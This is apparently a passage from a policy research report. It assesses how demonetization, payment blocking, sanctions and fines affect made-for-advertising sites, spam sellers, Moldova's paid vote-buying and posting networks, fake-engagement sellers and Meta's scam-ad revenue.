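The largest recorded loss of income happened in a mostly non-political trade. Made-for-advertising sites carry cheap content and a great many advertisements, and their owners make money on the difference between what visitors cost and what advertisers pay. In June 2023 the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, reported that these sites received about 15 per cent of its members' programmatic spending and 21 per cent of the advertisements, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Most of the advertisers hadn't known. (AdExchanger's *MFA Ad Spend Is Increasing. Is AI Slop To Blame?* gives 21 per cent as the share of budgets, apparently a confusion of the two figures.)

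A year later the share of spending was 4 per cent, according to MediaPost's *Yippee-Ki-Yay, MFA* (2024). *How MFA collapsed and signal quality became the new performance frontier* (2025), an opinion piece in the trade publication The Current, puts it at about 0.4 per cent by late 2025. If total spending had stayed the same, the sites' income from these advertisers would have fallen by 73 per cent in the first year and 97 per cent by late 2025.

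The next table compares these losses with the cuts platforms have made. The suspension figures assume one suspension a year and steady earnings.

| What happened | Share of income lost |
|---|---|
| Facebook suspends a page for two days | 0.5% |
| Facebook suspends a page for a month | 8% |
| X suspends payouts for 90 days | 25% |
| X's two cuts for aggregators | 52 to 60% |
| Owner of the $1,400 page would do better in another job | 71% |
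| Advertisers leave made-for-advertising sites, 2023 to 2024 | 73% |
| The same, 2023 to late 2025 | 97% |

Only the advertisers' withdrawal passes the 71 per cent mark, and by late 2025 it was large enough to hurt even an owner who counts only cash costs. It was in the advertisers' own interest to leave, because they were paying for advertisements that hardly anyone looked at properly. Companies that sell advertising space also began removing such sites for all advertisers, which protected brands that had taken no action themselves.

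There are reasons to discount the 97 per cent figure. The 2024 figure comes from 11 large advertisers that spent a total of $211 million, and companies that take part in such a benchmark are probably more careful than most. *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads*, by the advertising auditor Adalytics, reports that one Fortune 500 brand spent over $10 million on made-for-advertising sites, including purchases through private deals, social media and retailers. Advertisers may have moved some of their money into channels like these. Advertisers also differ a good deal. In early 2026 the better performers turned 54 per cent of their spending into advertisements that met the ANA benchmark's quality standard, while the worse ones managed 32 per cent, so a site can still seek out less careful advertisers.

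Made-for-advertising sites' share of spending also rose in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since 2023, AdExchanger reports. In the same quarter, "AI slop", AI content produced in bulk to earn advertising money, took between 1.3 and 2.4 per cent of programmatic spending on the open web. TAG, an industry body that works against advertising fraud, says this is comparable to the share of made-for-advertising sites. Even if the two categories don't overlap, together they probably take less than a third of what made-for-advertising sites took in 2023.

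AI sites may be harder to get rid of because their advertisements score well on the usual tests, such as whether they appear on screen and whether the visitor is a person. An advertiser who leaves a site only when its scores are poor will stay. No one has published how many site owners gave up after 2023, so we know much more about the fall in income than about the fall in output.

### Does telling advertisers change what they spend?

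The ANA's report seems to have worked largely because its findings were new to advertisers. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes experiments on how consumers and managers react to such news.

In the consumer experiment, 4,039 Americans chose a $25 gift card from one of six companies. Some then learned that their chosen company's advertisements had recently appeared on misinformation websites, and everyone had a chance to switch cards. About 17 per cent of those who learned this switched, compared with 4 per cent of those who did not. NewsGuard quotes this difference of 13 percentage points as a 13 per cent fall in demand. People who switched gave up an average of $9.85 in value, based on how much they had said they liked each card.

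The effect fell only to 10 points when people were told that automated platforms place the advertisements. Showing people a ranking of all six companies had an effect of 8 points and steered them towards companies that advertised less often on such sites. Regular customers switched less than occasional ones. Participants made one choice immediately after reading the news, and most shoppers will never see a list of where a company advertises.

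The managers Ahmad and colleagues surveyed were badly informed about where their companies' advertisements appeared. Only 20 per cent of the 442 thought their company's advertisements had appeared on misinformation sites, but this had happened to about 81 per cent of the companies that asked for a check and were in the data. Automated ad placement explains much of why advertisements appear on these sites. Among the 100 most active advertisers, about 80 per cent of those using advertising platforms in a given week had advertisements on misinformation sites, compared with 8 per cent of those that didn't use the platforms.

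Overall, learning about the platforms' role did not make the managers more likely to ask which platforms were safest. It did raise demand for this information by 36 points among 68 managers who had doubted that their company was involved but weren't sure. Ahmad and colleagues describe that result as exploratory because they hadn't planned to test this small group separately.

The experiments also didn't measure changes in anyone's advertising budget. They make it plausible that information changes spending, and the ANA case is better evidence that it can. But the ANA told advertisers they were wasting money, whereas an advertisement on a popular conspiracy site may sell products well. It isn't obvious that a brand would leave such a site if its customers never found out it advertised there.

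A publisher that loses its advertisers might turn to donations, merchandise or subscriptions. Ahmad and colleagues found that by 2021 only 2.7 per cent of American misinformation sites had paywalls, compared with 25 per cent of other sites. Merchandise may be a better substitute, judging by the German sites that the Global Disinformation Index studied. Operators of faceless AI pages would probably find merchandise harder to sell, because people give money to commentators they feel they know.

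### Honest publishers and disputed ratings

None of these studies counts the honest publishers that lose money by mistake, and there could be many. Suppose an advertising network has 100,000 sites, of which 1,000 are content mills. It uses a test that catches 90 per cent of the mills and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It will cut off 900 mills and 1,980 honest sites. (The numbers are invented, but any test this accurate will produce a similar result when mills are rare.)

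A wrongful suspension also hurts an honest publisher more than a justified one hurts a mill. A local newspaper website that earns $20,000 a month and spends $19,000 on staff loses 20 months of profit if a network suspends it for one month. The AI-run page in the earlier illustration loses about six weeks of profit. Longer suspensions would deter mills better, but they would also put more wrongly suspended newspapers out of business unless the network handled appeals quickly.

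What To Fix proposes suspensions of 30, 90 and then 365 days before a permanent ban, with independent bodies to settle disputes. A "false" rating would not count if the publisher successfully disputed it. If the publisher only corrected the story, the rating would still count, but with less weight as time passed. This seems sensible, because a page can apparently now publish a false story, collect the views and correct it afterwards.

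People also disagree about which publishers deserve the label. The list that Papadogiannakis and colleagues used includes One America News Network, a far-right American broadcaster whose website gets over 2.5 million visits a month. It has failed more than ten fact-checks, but it operates under its own name and its politics are obvious, unlike those of a disguised content mill. An advertising network might reasonably treat it as an unreliable publisher it can do business with, and the researchers acknowledge that networks could make this argument about many sites.

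Rules about conduct avoid some of this trouble. The definition of a made-for-advertising site depends on the site's purpose and how many advertisements it carries, and X's rule on war videos depends on whether a label is missing, so neither requires anyone to judge a political claim. But these rules don't cover someone who lies in an original video with few advertisements around it.

### The American reaction

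Demonetization has become a legal and political fight in the United States. Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships there in January 2025 and replaced them with notes written by users, which carry no penalties, so an American page can no longer lose its payouts because an outside fact-checker rated its posts false. In *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it’s also offering bonuses for viral content*, Silverman (2025) points out that Meta was revamping its payments for popular posts at the same time. His example is a false claim, spread hours after Trump's inauguration, that the immigration service was paying a bounty for reports of undocumented people.

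In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred two large advertising agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic, as a condition of their merger, from coordinating with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Clients can still decide where their own advertisements go.

In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Clare Melford, who leads the Global Disinformation Index, and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. It accused the five of pressing American platforms to censor and demonetize opinions they disliked.

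Politics aside, the critics have a serious argument. A handful of agencies and networks handle much of the world's online advertising. If they all use the same list of publishers to avoid, its author can take away most of a lawful publisher's income without a court or a hearing. Supporters of demonetization reply that the publisher's articles stay online and that advertisers have a right to choose whom they pay. I find this reply convincing for a single advertiser but weaker for a whole industry acting together.

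Acting together also makes exclusion effective, because a mill dropped by one network can move to another. The FTC's condition therefore restricts the strongest form of exclusion when the reason is political. A single client can still avoid unreliable sites, which is a weaker measure, but it needs someone to rate thousands of them, and the American government has now penalised the head of one of the main organisations that do so.

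In Europe, Meta is still committed to demonetizing disinformation because it signed the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, the successor to the 2022 Code. The EU's Digital Services Act also legally requires it to assess and reduce the risks its services create. But in its report on the second half of 2025, Meta (2026) says it is still evaluating how far its existing practices apply after the changes it announced in January 2025. If it also ends fact-checking in Europe, the "false" ratings that now lead to at least a short suspension will disappear there.

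## Case evidence on blocking payments

Payment blocking relies on a bank, card network or exchange that has no stake in the influence operation and may not know it exists, whereas an advertiser or platform that demonetizes a publisher withdraws its own money. A payment company could block a client's payment to a firm, the firm's payments to its workers, a customer's payment to a click farm, or a platform's payment to the owner of a page. The best measurements of payment blocking come from the trade in pills, replica watches and pirated software sold through spam email.

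### The banks behind email spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. They used software to visit the linked websites and group them by the business behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders and traced the money from 76 of them with help from the bank that had issued their payment cards.

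Most spammers earned commission by bringing customers to a sponsor, who ran the shops and took the payments. Many websites could therefore depend on one bank account. Three banks handled payments for the shops advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam, but the researchers could not measure the banks' share of sales. They assumed that all of a sponsor's shops used the same bank, and their test orders nearly always supported this.

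Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A new web domain could cost less than a dollar, while a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange. Only Visa and Mastercard reached enough of the spammers' Western customers. The security publication Virus Bulletin agreed that the banks were an important bottleneck. But its article *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that much spam didn't sell anything directly.

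### What happened when brands complained

From November 2011, brand owners bought counterfeit goods from the shops and reported them to the card networks, which identified the shops' banks and threatened them with fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 25 programmes selling medicines and 15 selling software. The researchers attempted 676 purchases over about two years, completed 429, and obtained data on roughly 170 complaints.

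Nearly all the accounts that brands complained about disappeared within 30 days. The next table shows what happened when the researchers tried to buy from the same programme again. Because accounts also close for other reasons, the table includes accounts that went out of use without a complaint.

| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
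|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Succeeded through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but it is much less clear that they forced sellers to close. For medicines, the share of accounts with no further successful purchases was slightly lower after a complaint than without one. For software, the share was twice as high after a complaint, but this was only 6 of 16 accounts.

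The software sellers' own messages are better evidence that they closed. In late November 2011, one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. A Latvian bank that some of them used had been caught in a banking crisis at about the same time, so the complaints may not fully explain the closures.

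McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because it targeted every programme and pursued each new account. Any bank that took on one of these programmes could expect trouble within weeks. Complaints about medicines were less comprehensive, and medicine sellers had a larger and more profitable business to defend.

Changing banks was expensive even for sellers who stayed in business. Banks that accepted risky merchants commonly held back 10 per cent of each merchant's income for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller taking $1 million a month could therefore have $600,000 held at the bank, and could lose all of it if the account closed after a complaint based on a purchase of a few tens of dollars.

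Sellers also found ways around the complaints. Two programmes that sold software dropped the complaining company's products but kept selling other companies' products, and their banks kept their accounts open. The share of medicine payments that carried a false description of the shop's business, such as cosmetics or groceries, rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to nearly 70 per cent in the last two months of the study. One software programme took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account.

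Some pharmacies asked customers for photo ID to keep out test buyers and protect their bank accounts, but the checks drove away customers. One spammer complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders now went through.

### Why influence operations are harder to cut off

A spam shop needs thousands of strangers to pay it, and it can't expect most of them to learn an unfamiliar payment method. Some shops that could no longer take card payments tried PayPal and Bitcoin, without success. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found a similar pattern in the leaked database of vDOS, which knocked websites offline for paying customers. After researchers and law enforcement disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch.

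Sellers of fake engagement also have many customers. But the ten that NATO's strategic communications centre bought from in 2025 all accepted cryptocurrency, so blocking card payments would no longer hurt them much. They may already have lost the customers who won't pay with cryptocurrency.

A disinformation-for-hire firm needs only a few clients, and they can switch to another payment method if one is blocked. A state client may also own the bank that handles its payments. The payments easiest to block are those the firm makes abroad to buy advertising or pay local workers.

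Blocking payments also requires someone who will keep filing complaints. The software companies were losing sales and had a legal right to act against counterfeiters, but a false story about an election has no trademark owner to complain about it. Social media platforms could take on this role against click farms by making test purchases and reporting the sellers' wallets to the exchanges, but they lose less from fake likes than a software company loses from piracy.

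### Moldova's $39 million

Moldova held a presidential election and a referendum on joining the European Union in October 2024. Police accused Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman convicted over a $1 billion bank fraud, of sending $39 million to Moldovans that September and October to buy votes for the pro-Russian side. The money went through Promsvyazbank (PSB), a sanctioned Russian state bank, in about a million transfers, according to RFE/RL. Shor denied wrongdoing, as Dysa (2024) reported in *Moldova police say businessman Shor channelled $24 million to pay off voters*.

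The network had drawn in about 138,000 Moldovans since April and opened PSB accounts for them, according to police figures reported by DW. Split equally, the money would come to about $283 each. According to the European Press Prize, an undercover reporter who joined the network got a similar amount, 30,000 roubles (roughly $300).

PSB was already under international sanctions, which make it difficult for a Western bank to deal with it. But a transfer between two PSB accounts doesn't need to involve a Western bank. Recipients could use the money through PSB's app, although they still had to convert roubles into something they could spend in Moldova.

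The authorities shut down 97 of the network's Telegram chatbots that October, according to Espreso. Euromaidan Press' *Russia-based oligarch funneled $39 million into vote-buying scheme in Moldova* reports that they also fined about 500 people for accepting payments. That was fewer than one in 250 of the people in the network. At those odds, a fine would have had to be $78,000 for the expected penalty to equal the average payment. Later cases may have raised the odds of being fined, but a voter deciding in October could only have known about the early ones.

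Buying votes differs from running fake accounts, but PSB accounts were also used to pay people to post before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. Police chief Viorel Cernăuțeanu described the change in Adnkronos' *Moldova, BBC discovers network offering money in exchange for posts* (2025): "In 2024, the focus of Shor's campaign was money, now it's disinformation."

### Three thousand lei a month

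Two reporters from the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă joined the new network under false names. *Kremlin’s Digital Army* (2025) describes online classes that taught supporters of Shor's political bloc to run accounts on TikTok and Facebook. The organisers then invited the most diligent to a paid project called InfoLider. One organiser, who called himself Adam, told them that their pay came directly from Moscow.

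The newspaper's second investigation, *Kremlin's Digital Army (II)*, gives the pay scale. Recruits assigned 100 posts a month earned 3,000 lei (about $170) for completing more than 80 per cent of them, and 600 lei for completing 30 to 40 per cent. The top rate works out at $1.70 to $2.10 a post. That is expensive for text, especially as the organisers told recruits to reword posts with ChatGPT. The organisers were evidently paying mostly for a real Moldovan with a believable account.

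The network usually paid recruits through a PSB account, but Adam also offered to send euros from Germany, France or Britain to a Moldovan bank card, which he said left "no traces at all". Others received USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The second reporter was paid about $130 in USDT in two instalments and could not trace the sender. The BBC, whose reporter had also infiltrated the network, filmed a coordinator asking someone to bring cash from Moscow for salaries, according to UNN's *Russian fake news network wants to influence elections in Moldova*. Radio Moldova reported that the coordinator offered the BBC reporter an extra 200 lei an hour, in cash, to conduct an informal opinion poll.

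The network had recruited about 200 people by August. DFRLab's *Paid to post* linked it to 253 accounts, which had published 28,708 posts and received about 55 million views. If all 200 recruits had earned the top rate, their pay would have totaled $34,000 a month, compared with nearly $20 million a month for the alleged vote-buying. A system that flags large or numerous transfers might catch payments to 138,000 voters, but it could much more easily miss 200 small salaries, and a single courier could carry a month's pay in cash.

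### What Moldova's measures changed

By the summer of 2025, several authorities were trying to block the payments. The EU sanctioned A7, a payment company that PSB had created and Shor partly owned, for sending money to Moldovan voters the year before. A7 said its work would continue undisturbed, according to Reuters' *EU-sanctioned Russian payments firm A7 tells clients not to worry* (2025). In August, Moldovan police warned people not to use Taito, an app that StopFake describes as part of Shor's interference. Searches in early September found USDT transfers worth more than 3 million lei (about $170,000), according to Ziarul de Gardă. That amount would have paid all 200 recruits for five months.

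The largest disruption was a joint British and Moldovan operation against a fund of about $100 million in cryptocurrency. Rowley, Rosca and Zamosteanu report in *UK helped detect Russian tycoon’s $107M crypto war chest* that the operation is thought to have slowed both vote-buying and propaganda, and that at least four prosecutions are using the evidence. Nobody has published a figure for payments to voters in 2025 comparable to the $39 million, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

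The effect on the paid posters is clearer. In late July an organiser told them that their PSB payments should have arrived, so Ziarul de Gardă concluded that this route was still open despite the authorities' efforts. On 25 August a message saying the project would stop for lack of money appeared and was deleted within seconds. The next day an organiser blamed the delay in payments on the cost and paperwork of Shor's street protests, and promised to pay everyone. The undercover reporter received her second payment about two weeks before the election.

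The network kept posting despite its money troubles. DFRLab found that 44 per cent of the network's posts dated from July to September, when the authorities were pressing hardest. The approaching election would have increased activity anyway, and there might have been more posts without the measures, but the published counts show no sign that the measures reduced output.

Fake accounts continued to promote similar messages after the election. The *Report on Public Awareness of Information Manipulation*, from Moldova's Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation, describes 259 TikTok accounts that published 14,370 posts between 1 January and 14 April 2026. That is about 138 a day, compared with roughly 150 a day for the InfoLider network in the months before the election. The centre does not say who paid for the TikTok accounts. It also found 175 Facebook accounts that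 promoted Shor's political allies, among other things, and Facebook removed them all.

Some payments remained open to control after the move to cryptocurrency. A7 has its own rouble-pegged coin, A7A5, which StopFake considers immune to Western sanctions. But Smith (2026), in *The Financial Architecture of Election Interference*, found that payments for political work in Moldova were mainly in USDT. Workers presumably prefer a coin they can easily spend or exchange, but the private company that issues USDT can freeze it. This gives the authorities an opportunity to block payments to workers even when the client is out of reach.

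Payments also leave records that investigators can use. The blockchain analytics firm Elliptic analysed leaked company files and found that wallets linked to A7 and related businesses handled $8 billion in cryptocurrency in 18 months (summarised by UNITED24 Media in *Moldova’s Fugitive Oligarch Ilan Shor Exposed Running $8 Billion Crypto Network*). Most of that was probably not for politics, since A7's main business is settling Russia's foreign trade. But the same files led investigators to an app that paid activists in Moldova. Blocking the payments immediately would have revealed much less about the organisation, so investigators sometimes have reason to let payments continue for a while.

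Shor's backers can also replace frozen funds if they still want the work done. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Firms linked to Roman Abramovich revealed to be funding fugitive Moldovan fraudster* (2026) traces some of his money to companies linked to the Russian oligarchs Roman Abramovich and Arkady Rotenberg.

### Ten payments to sellers of fake engagement

The NATO centre asked Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, a government agency that analyses suspicious payments, to trace the centre's ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers in 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that the agency could reliably trace only four.

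Blockchains are public, so anyone can see coins move from one address to another. But the other six payments could be traced only as far as Cryptomus or Heleket, two services that process payments for merchants. These services pool many customers' coins, and only their internal records show whose money is whose. A court could demand those records, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues consider Heleket a higher-risk service because its identity checks are unclear and it has little regulatory oversight.

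The four traceable payments went to addresses at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The agency could then add up everything those addresses had received. The letters in the sellers' labels indicate a supposed country, which nobody has verified.

| Seller | Period | Incoming payments | Total received | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | September 2023 to October 2025 | 681 | $265,261 | $10,202 |
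| UK2 | July 2023 to October 2025 | 1,307 | $123,714 | $4,418 |
| US1 | April 2023 to October 2025 | 42 | $36,152 | $1,205 |
| UK1 | January to October 2025 | 77 | $7,808 | $781 |

These are minimum figures for income, since a seller can have many addresses. They don't measure profit, because sellers that resell other suppliers' engagement have to pay for it. They also don't show how many customers each seller had. For example, most of RU1's money arrived through Cryptomus, which may combine several customers' purchases in one transfer.

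A small business that takes in $10,000 a month can supply a lot of fake engagement. The NATO centre paid about $2.30 per thousand likes, views, comments and shares. At that price, RU1's $265,000 would have bought around 115 million of them. Anti-money-laundering systems that focus on large sums would be unlikely to flag a business this small.

The small sums also suggest that these sellers could not afford much disruption. If an exchange froze a month of RU1's income, the seller would lose $10,000, far more than the cost of a few test purchases. But sellers can get a new cryptocurrency address for almost nothing, whereas spam shops needed weeks to get a new merchant account. Exchanges would therefore have to identify the person behind the account and refuse that person's next application too.

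RU1's payments fell sharply after 2024, a year with many elections. Political customers may have stopped buying, but RU1 could also have moved to other addresses.

### Sanctions on contractors, payment firms and hosts

Sanctions may achieve little when the client, firm and staff are all in the same country. The Social Design Agency kept working for the Russian presidency despite American, British and EU sanctions, and at least some of the people who wrote for Doppelgänger received cash in roubles. Sanctions could hinder the agency's purchases abroad, such as advertisements on Facebook, if the sellers check who is really paying.

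Influence operators also buy web hosting from abroad. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a hosting company that it accused of enabling Russian information manipulation and cyberattacks. The business moved its assets to other companies and continued under new names. Even a successful ban on one host would add little to an operator's costs while other hosts are willing to take its business. In 2011 Levchenko and colleagues found hosts that charged as little as $30 a month and promised to ignore complaints.

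Payments to RU1 may be easier to block because EU law prohibits companies from providing cryptocurrency wallets to Russian nationals and residents. In October 2025, the EU extended the ban to other cryptocurrency services. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say that Binance could be in breach if the ban covers RU1's owner and the part of Binance that serves RU1 is subject to EU law. Neither condition has been established. The ban would not affect UK2, which sells the same product, unless its owner turned out to be Russian.

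### Identity checks on payout accounts

A platform that pays page owners is better placed than a bank to find hidden propagandists, because it can see both the page and the account that receives the money. It could require proof of identity before the first payment and ban the person as well as the page. Someone who runs dozens of pages would then lose the income from all of them at once.

An identity check alone would not have stopped the best-known page owners. Geeth Sooriyapura used his own name when he taught Sri Lankans to earn money from British anger about migration. A check establishes who is being paid, but it doesn't establish whether a page presented as British is run from Colombo. The platform would have to compare the payee's country with the page's purported country and act on any mismatch, or at least show readers the country where the money goes.

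The NATO centre's experiment offers some indirect evidence on evasion. The team bought accounts that were ready to run advertisements on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, but left VKontakte out of this test because the Russian network requires a complicated identity check run with the government. So a strict check can be an obstacle. These accounts were for spending money, though, and receiving it is harder to fake because the owner needs a bank account or wallet.

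A banned owner can still collect money through someone else's account. Payment processors charged risky spam merchants 10 per cent or more of their income. If the owner of the page that earned $1,400 a month paid a friend 10 per cent to collect the money, the page's monthly profit would fall from $988 to $848. That is a modest cost for getting around a lifetime ban, though the friend might keep the money.

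Platforms could also hold money back, as banks do. If a platform withheld ten per cent of that page's payouts over six months, it would hold $840, which the owner would lose if the page were banned for deception. If the platform delayed every payout by two months, the owner would stand to lose $2,800, almost three months' profit. An honest publisher would eventually get everything, but a new local news site might struggle to pay its writers while it waited.

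### Lawful users and political misuse

Payment systems serve so many people that a broad block can do a lot of harm. Cutting off Cryptomus would affect every merchant that uses it, because outsiders can't separate the click farms' coins from anyone else's. Blocking all transfers from Russia to Moldova would also stop money that people working in Russia send to their families. Identity checks exclude people without the right documents, and a leak of the records could endanger writers who use pseudonyms for safety.

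Operators also collect identity information. *Interfering from Exile*, by Nazari, Kubś and colleagues, describes a Telegram bot that advertised Shor's protests in August 2025 and asked users for their passport details, location and a picture of their face. Shor had publicly offered protesters $3,000 a month. People who registered gave a sanctioned network enough information to identify or pressure them later, even if they were never paid.

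A government or payment company could also block payments to lawful political opponents. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers, much as they already refused some online gambling payments. Discover's *How to stop spammers* noted that the proposal raised civil liberties concerns even when used against counterfeit pills. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables.

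Moldova's government had strong evidence of illegal payments, but it was also acting against its political opponents shortly before an election. The electoral commission annulled the registration of a party aligned with Shor, but an appeal court reversed the decision, according to DFRLab. The paid network had been posting for months that the government was censoring its critics. A mistaken block would have made that claim more believable.

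To complain about a spam shop, a brand had to buy something from it, show that the item was counterfeit and identify the account that received the money. A similar safeguard for influence operations would require evidence that a particular account was used to sell fake engagement or to pay people to post while hiding who was paying. The bank would not have to judge whether the posts were true, and the account holder would have a specific accusation to contest.

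## Enforcement records on fines, settlements and forfeitures

A fine works only if a court or regulator can identify the offender and collect the money. In theory, it deters when the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain from the offense. Enforcement records rarely show that chance because they leave out offenders who were never caught, but they show what some offenders agreed to pay and, in a few cases, what the operation earned or cost.

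### Sellers and contractors

Devumi, a Florida company, sold fake followers, views and likes to celebrities, businesses and others. According to a legal commentary published by NYU, the company kept at least 3.5 million automated accounts and filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers. The New York Times put its revenue at about $15 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Selling Likes And Followers Has Been Ruled Illegal By the FTC*.

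In 2019 the FTC obtained a $2.5 million judgment against Devumi's owner, German Calas. The judgment equalled the amount the FTC alleged he had received from Devumi or its parent company, according to the consumer education site FoolProofMe, so the FTC was trying only to recover his gain. It then suspended all but $250,000 because of his finances, according to the law firm Manatt's *Keeping It Real*. Devumi and Calas also agreed to pay New York $50,000. The two payments total 2 per cent of Devumi's revenue, or about $5 for each follower order.

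Devumi had already closed in 2018, after The New York Times exposed it, so the FTC's order can't have ended the business. The order didn't end the trade either, since the NATO centre easily found ten sellers in 2025.

New York did better against a group of contractors. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was considering repealing net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign to make repeal look popular, according to NYSSCPA (2021), the New York accountants' society. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that the campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments, which works out at 49 cents each. The contractors were "lead generators", firms that collect potential customers' contact details.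 They copied names and addresses they already had and claimed these people had joined the campaign. One firm used details from a data breach.

Three of the firms agreed in May 2021 to pay penalties totaling $4.4 million (Shepardson, 2021). Three more settled two years later for a total of $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The six firms together agreed to pay $5.0 million, about a fifth more than the whole campaign had cost. Some of them had also worked on other campaigns, so part of the money may relate to those.

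If the firms had kept the entire $4.2 million as profit, these penalties would have deterred them only if they expected at least an 84 per cent chance of paying. Their real profit was smaller, so a lower chance would have been enough. But the first settlements came four years after the comments, and the FCC had repealed the rules in the meantime.

The broadband companies that paid for the campaign were not penalized. New York's attorney general found that they had ignored red flags, but found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud". A client in that position is safer not asking how a contractor gets its results. Economists who recommend fining whoever commissions the work hope for the opposite, that clients will supervise contractors closely.

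### The AI-voiced Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone the voice and chose a local political operative's number to display as the caller ID. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Kramer said he did it to warn people about the technology.

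The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and confirmed it that September. It relied on a law against falsifying caller ID, as Inside Global Tech (2024) points out, so it did not have to prove that the message had kept anyone from voting. The FCC gave Kramer 30 days to pay before it would ask the Justice Department to collect the money, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine for Election Interference Deepfake Robocalls*. No payment has become public. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges that included voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The acquittal did not cancel the fine, which is a separate civil penalty.

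Lingo Telecom put the calls on the telephone network but had no part in writing the message. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for breaking caller ID rules, and Lingo settled for $1 million seven months after the calls. Penalties are much easier to collect from a phone company than from a consultant, because a phone company has a business to protect and needs the regulator's goodwill.

### What Meta expected to pay

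Internal Meta documents seen by Reuters show how the company weighed fines against income. The documents concern scam advertisements, such as false investment offers, rather than influence operations. The reporting appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In November 2024 Meta staff wrote that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a celebrity or brand. Staff elsewhere anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. At that rate, these ads would bring in $1 billion in 52 days. In February 2025 managers told the team that vets suspicious advertisers not to take any action that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue. This limit, about $135 million in the first half of 2025, included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers.

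These figures are revenue, not profit. When Meta rejects a scam ad, it can sell the space to the next bidder, so it loses less than the scammer would have paid. A $1 billion penalty would exceed Meta's yearly gain from scam ads only if that gain was below 14 per cent of the $7 billion in yearly revenue. Outsiders don't have the auction data to check whether it was.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 per cent in 18 months.

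Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems rate fraud as at least 95 per cent certain. It charges advertisers it suspects with less certainty a higher price, which works like a fine. A commentary in Lawfare argues that this gives Meta a reason to keep accepting risky ads, because it keeps the surcharge. Stone had told Reuters that in tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. If he is right, the surcharge deters some scammers, but unlike a regulator's fine, it also brings Meta money.

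Influence operations bring Meta far less money than scams. Meta earned an estimated $338,000 from Doppelgänger's ads, all of it after the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023. Bouchaud and colleagues found that Meta accepted almost anything as the name of the ads' sponsor, including a full stop, a zero and the word "Fake". Advertisers had to prove their identity only if they declared their ads political, so the campaign didn't declare them.

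The 8,000 ads earned Meta about $42 each. If a regulator caught one ad in a hundred, a fine of $4,200 per ad would cancel the revenue. A fine not much larger would also make it cheaper for Meta to check advertisers, since a company that verifies them for Google had quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser.

### Taiwan's price per advertisement

Taiwan tried a much larger fine of this kind. It first required platforms to verify people who advertised financial products, and Meta asked for more time. In 2024 Taiwan extended the rule to all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying.

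Taiwan's government credits its stricter rules with a 96 per cent fall in investment scam ads and a 94 per cent fall in scam ads that impersonate people. It had also built an AI system to scan ads and a website where people could report them, so these falls can't be attributed to verification alone. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent in the countries that required it.

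Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations. Before the new rules, ads that broke Meta's policies had brought in about $342 million a year there, and 1,900 fines would have cancelled out that revenue. Meta evidently took the threat seriously, so Taiwan had little to collect. A low total can therefore mean that a penalty worked, although in Devumi's case it meant that the owner couldn't pay.

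Meta's systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, which recovered much of the lost revenue. This would be less of a problem with a political campaign, because an ad meant to turn Germans against Ukraine is of little use in Brazil. A content mill could switch countries more easily, because its operators don't care which country's readers they anger.

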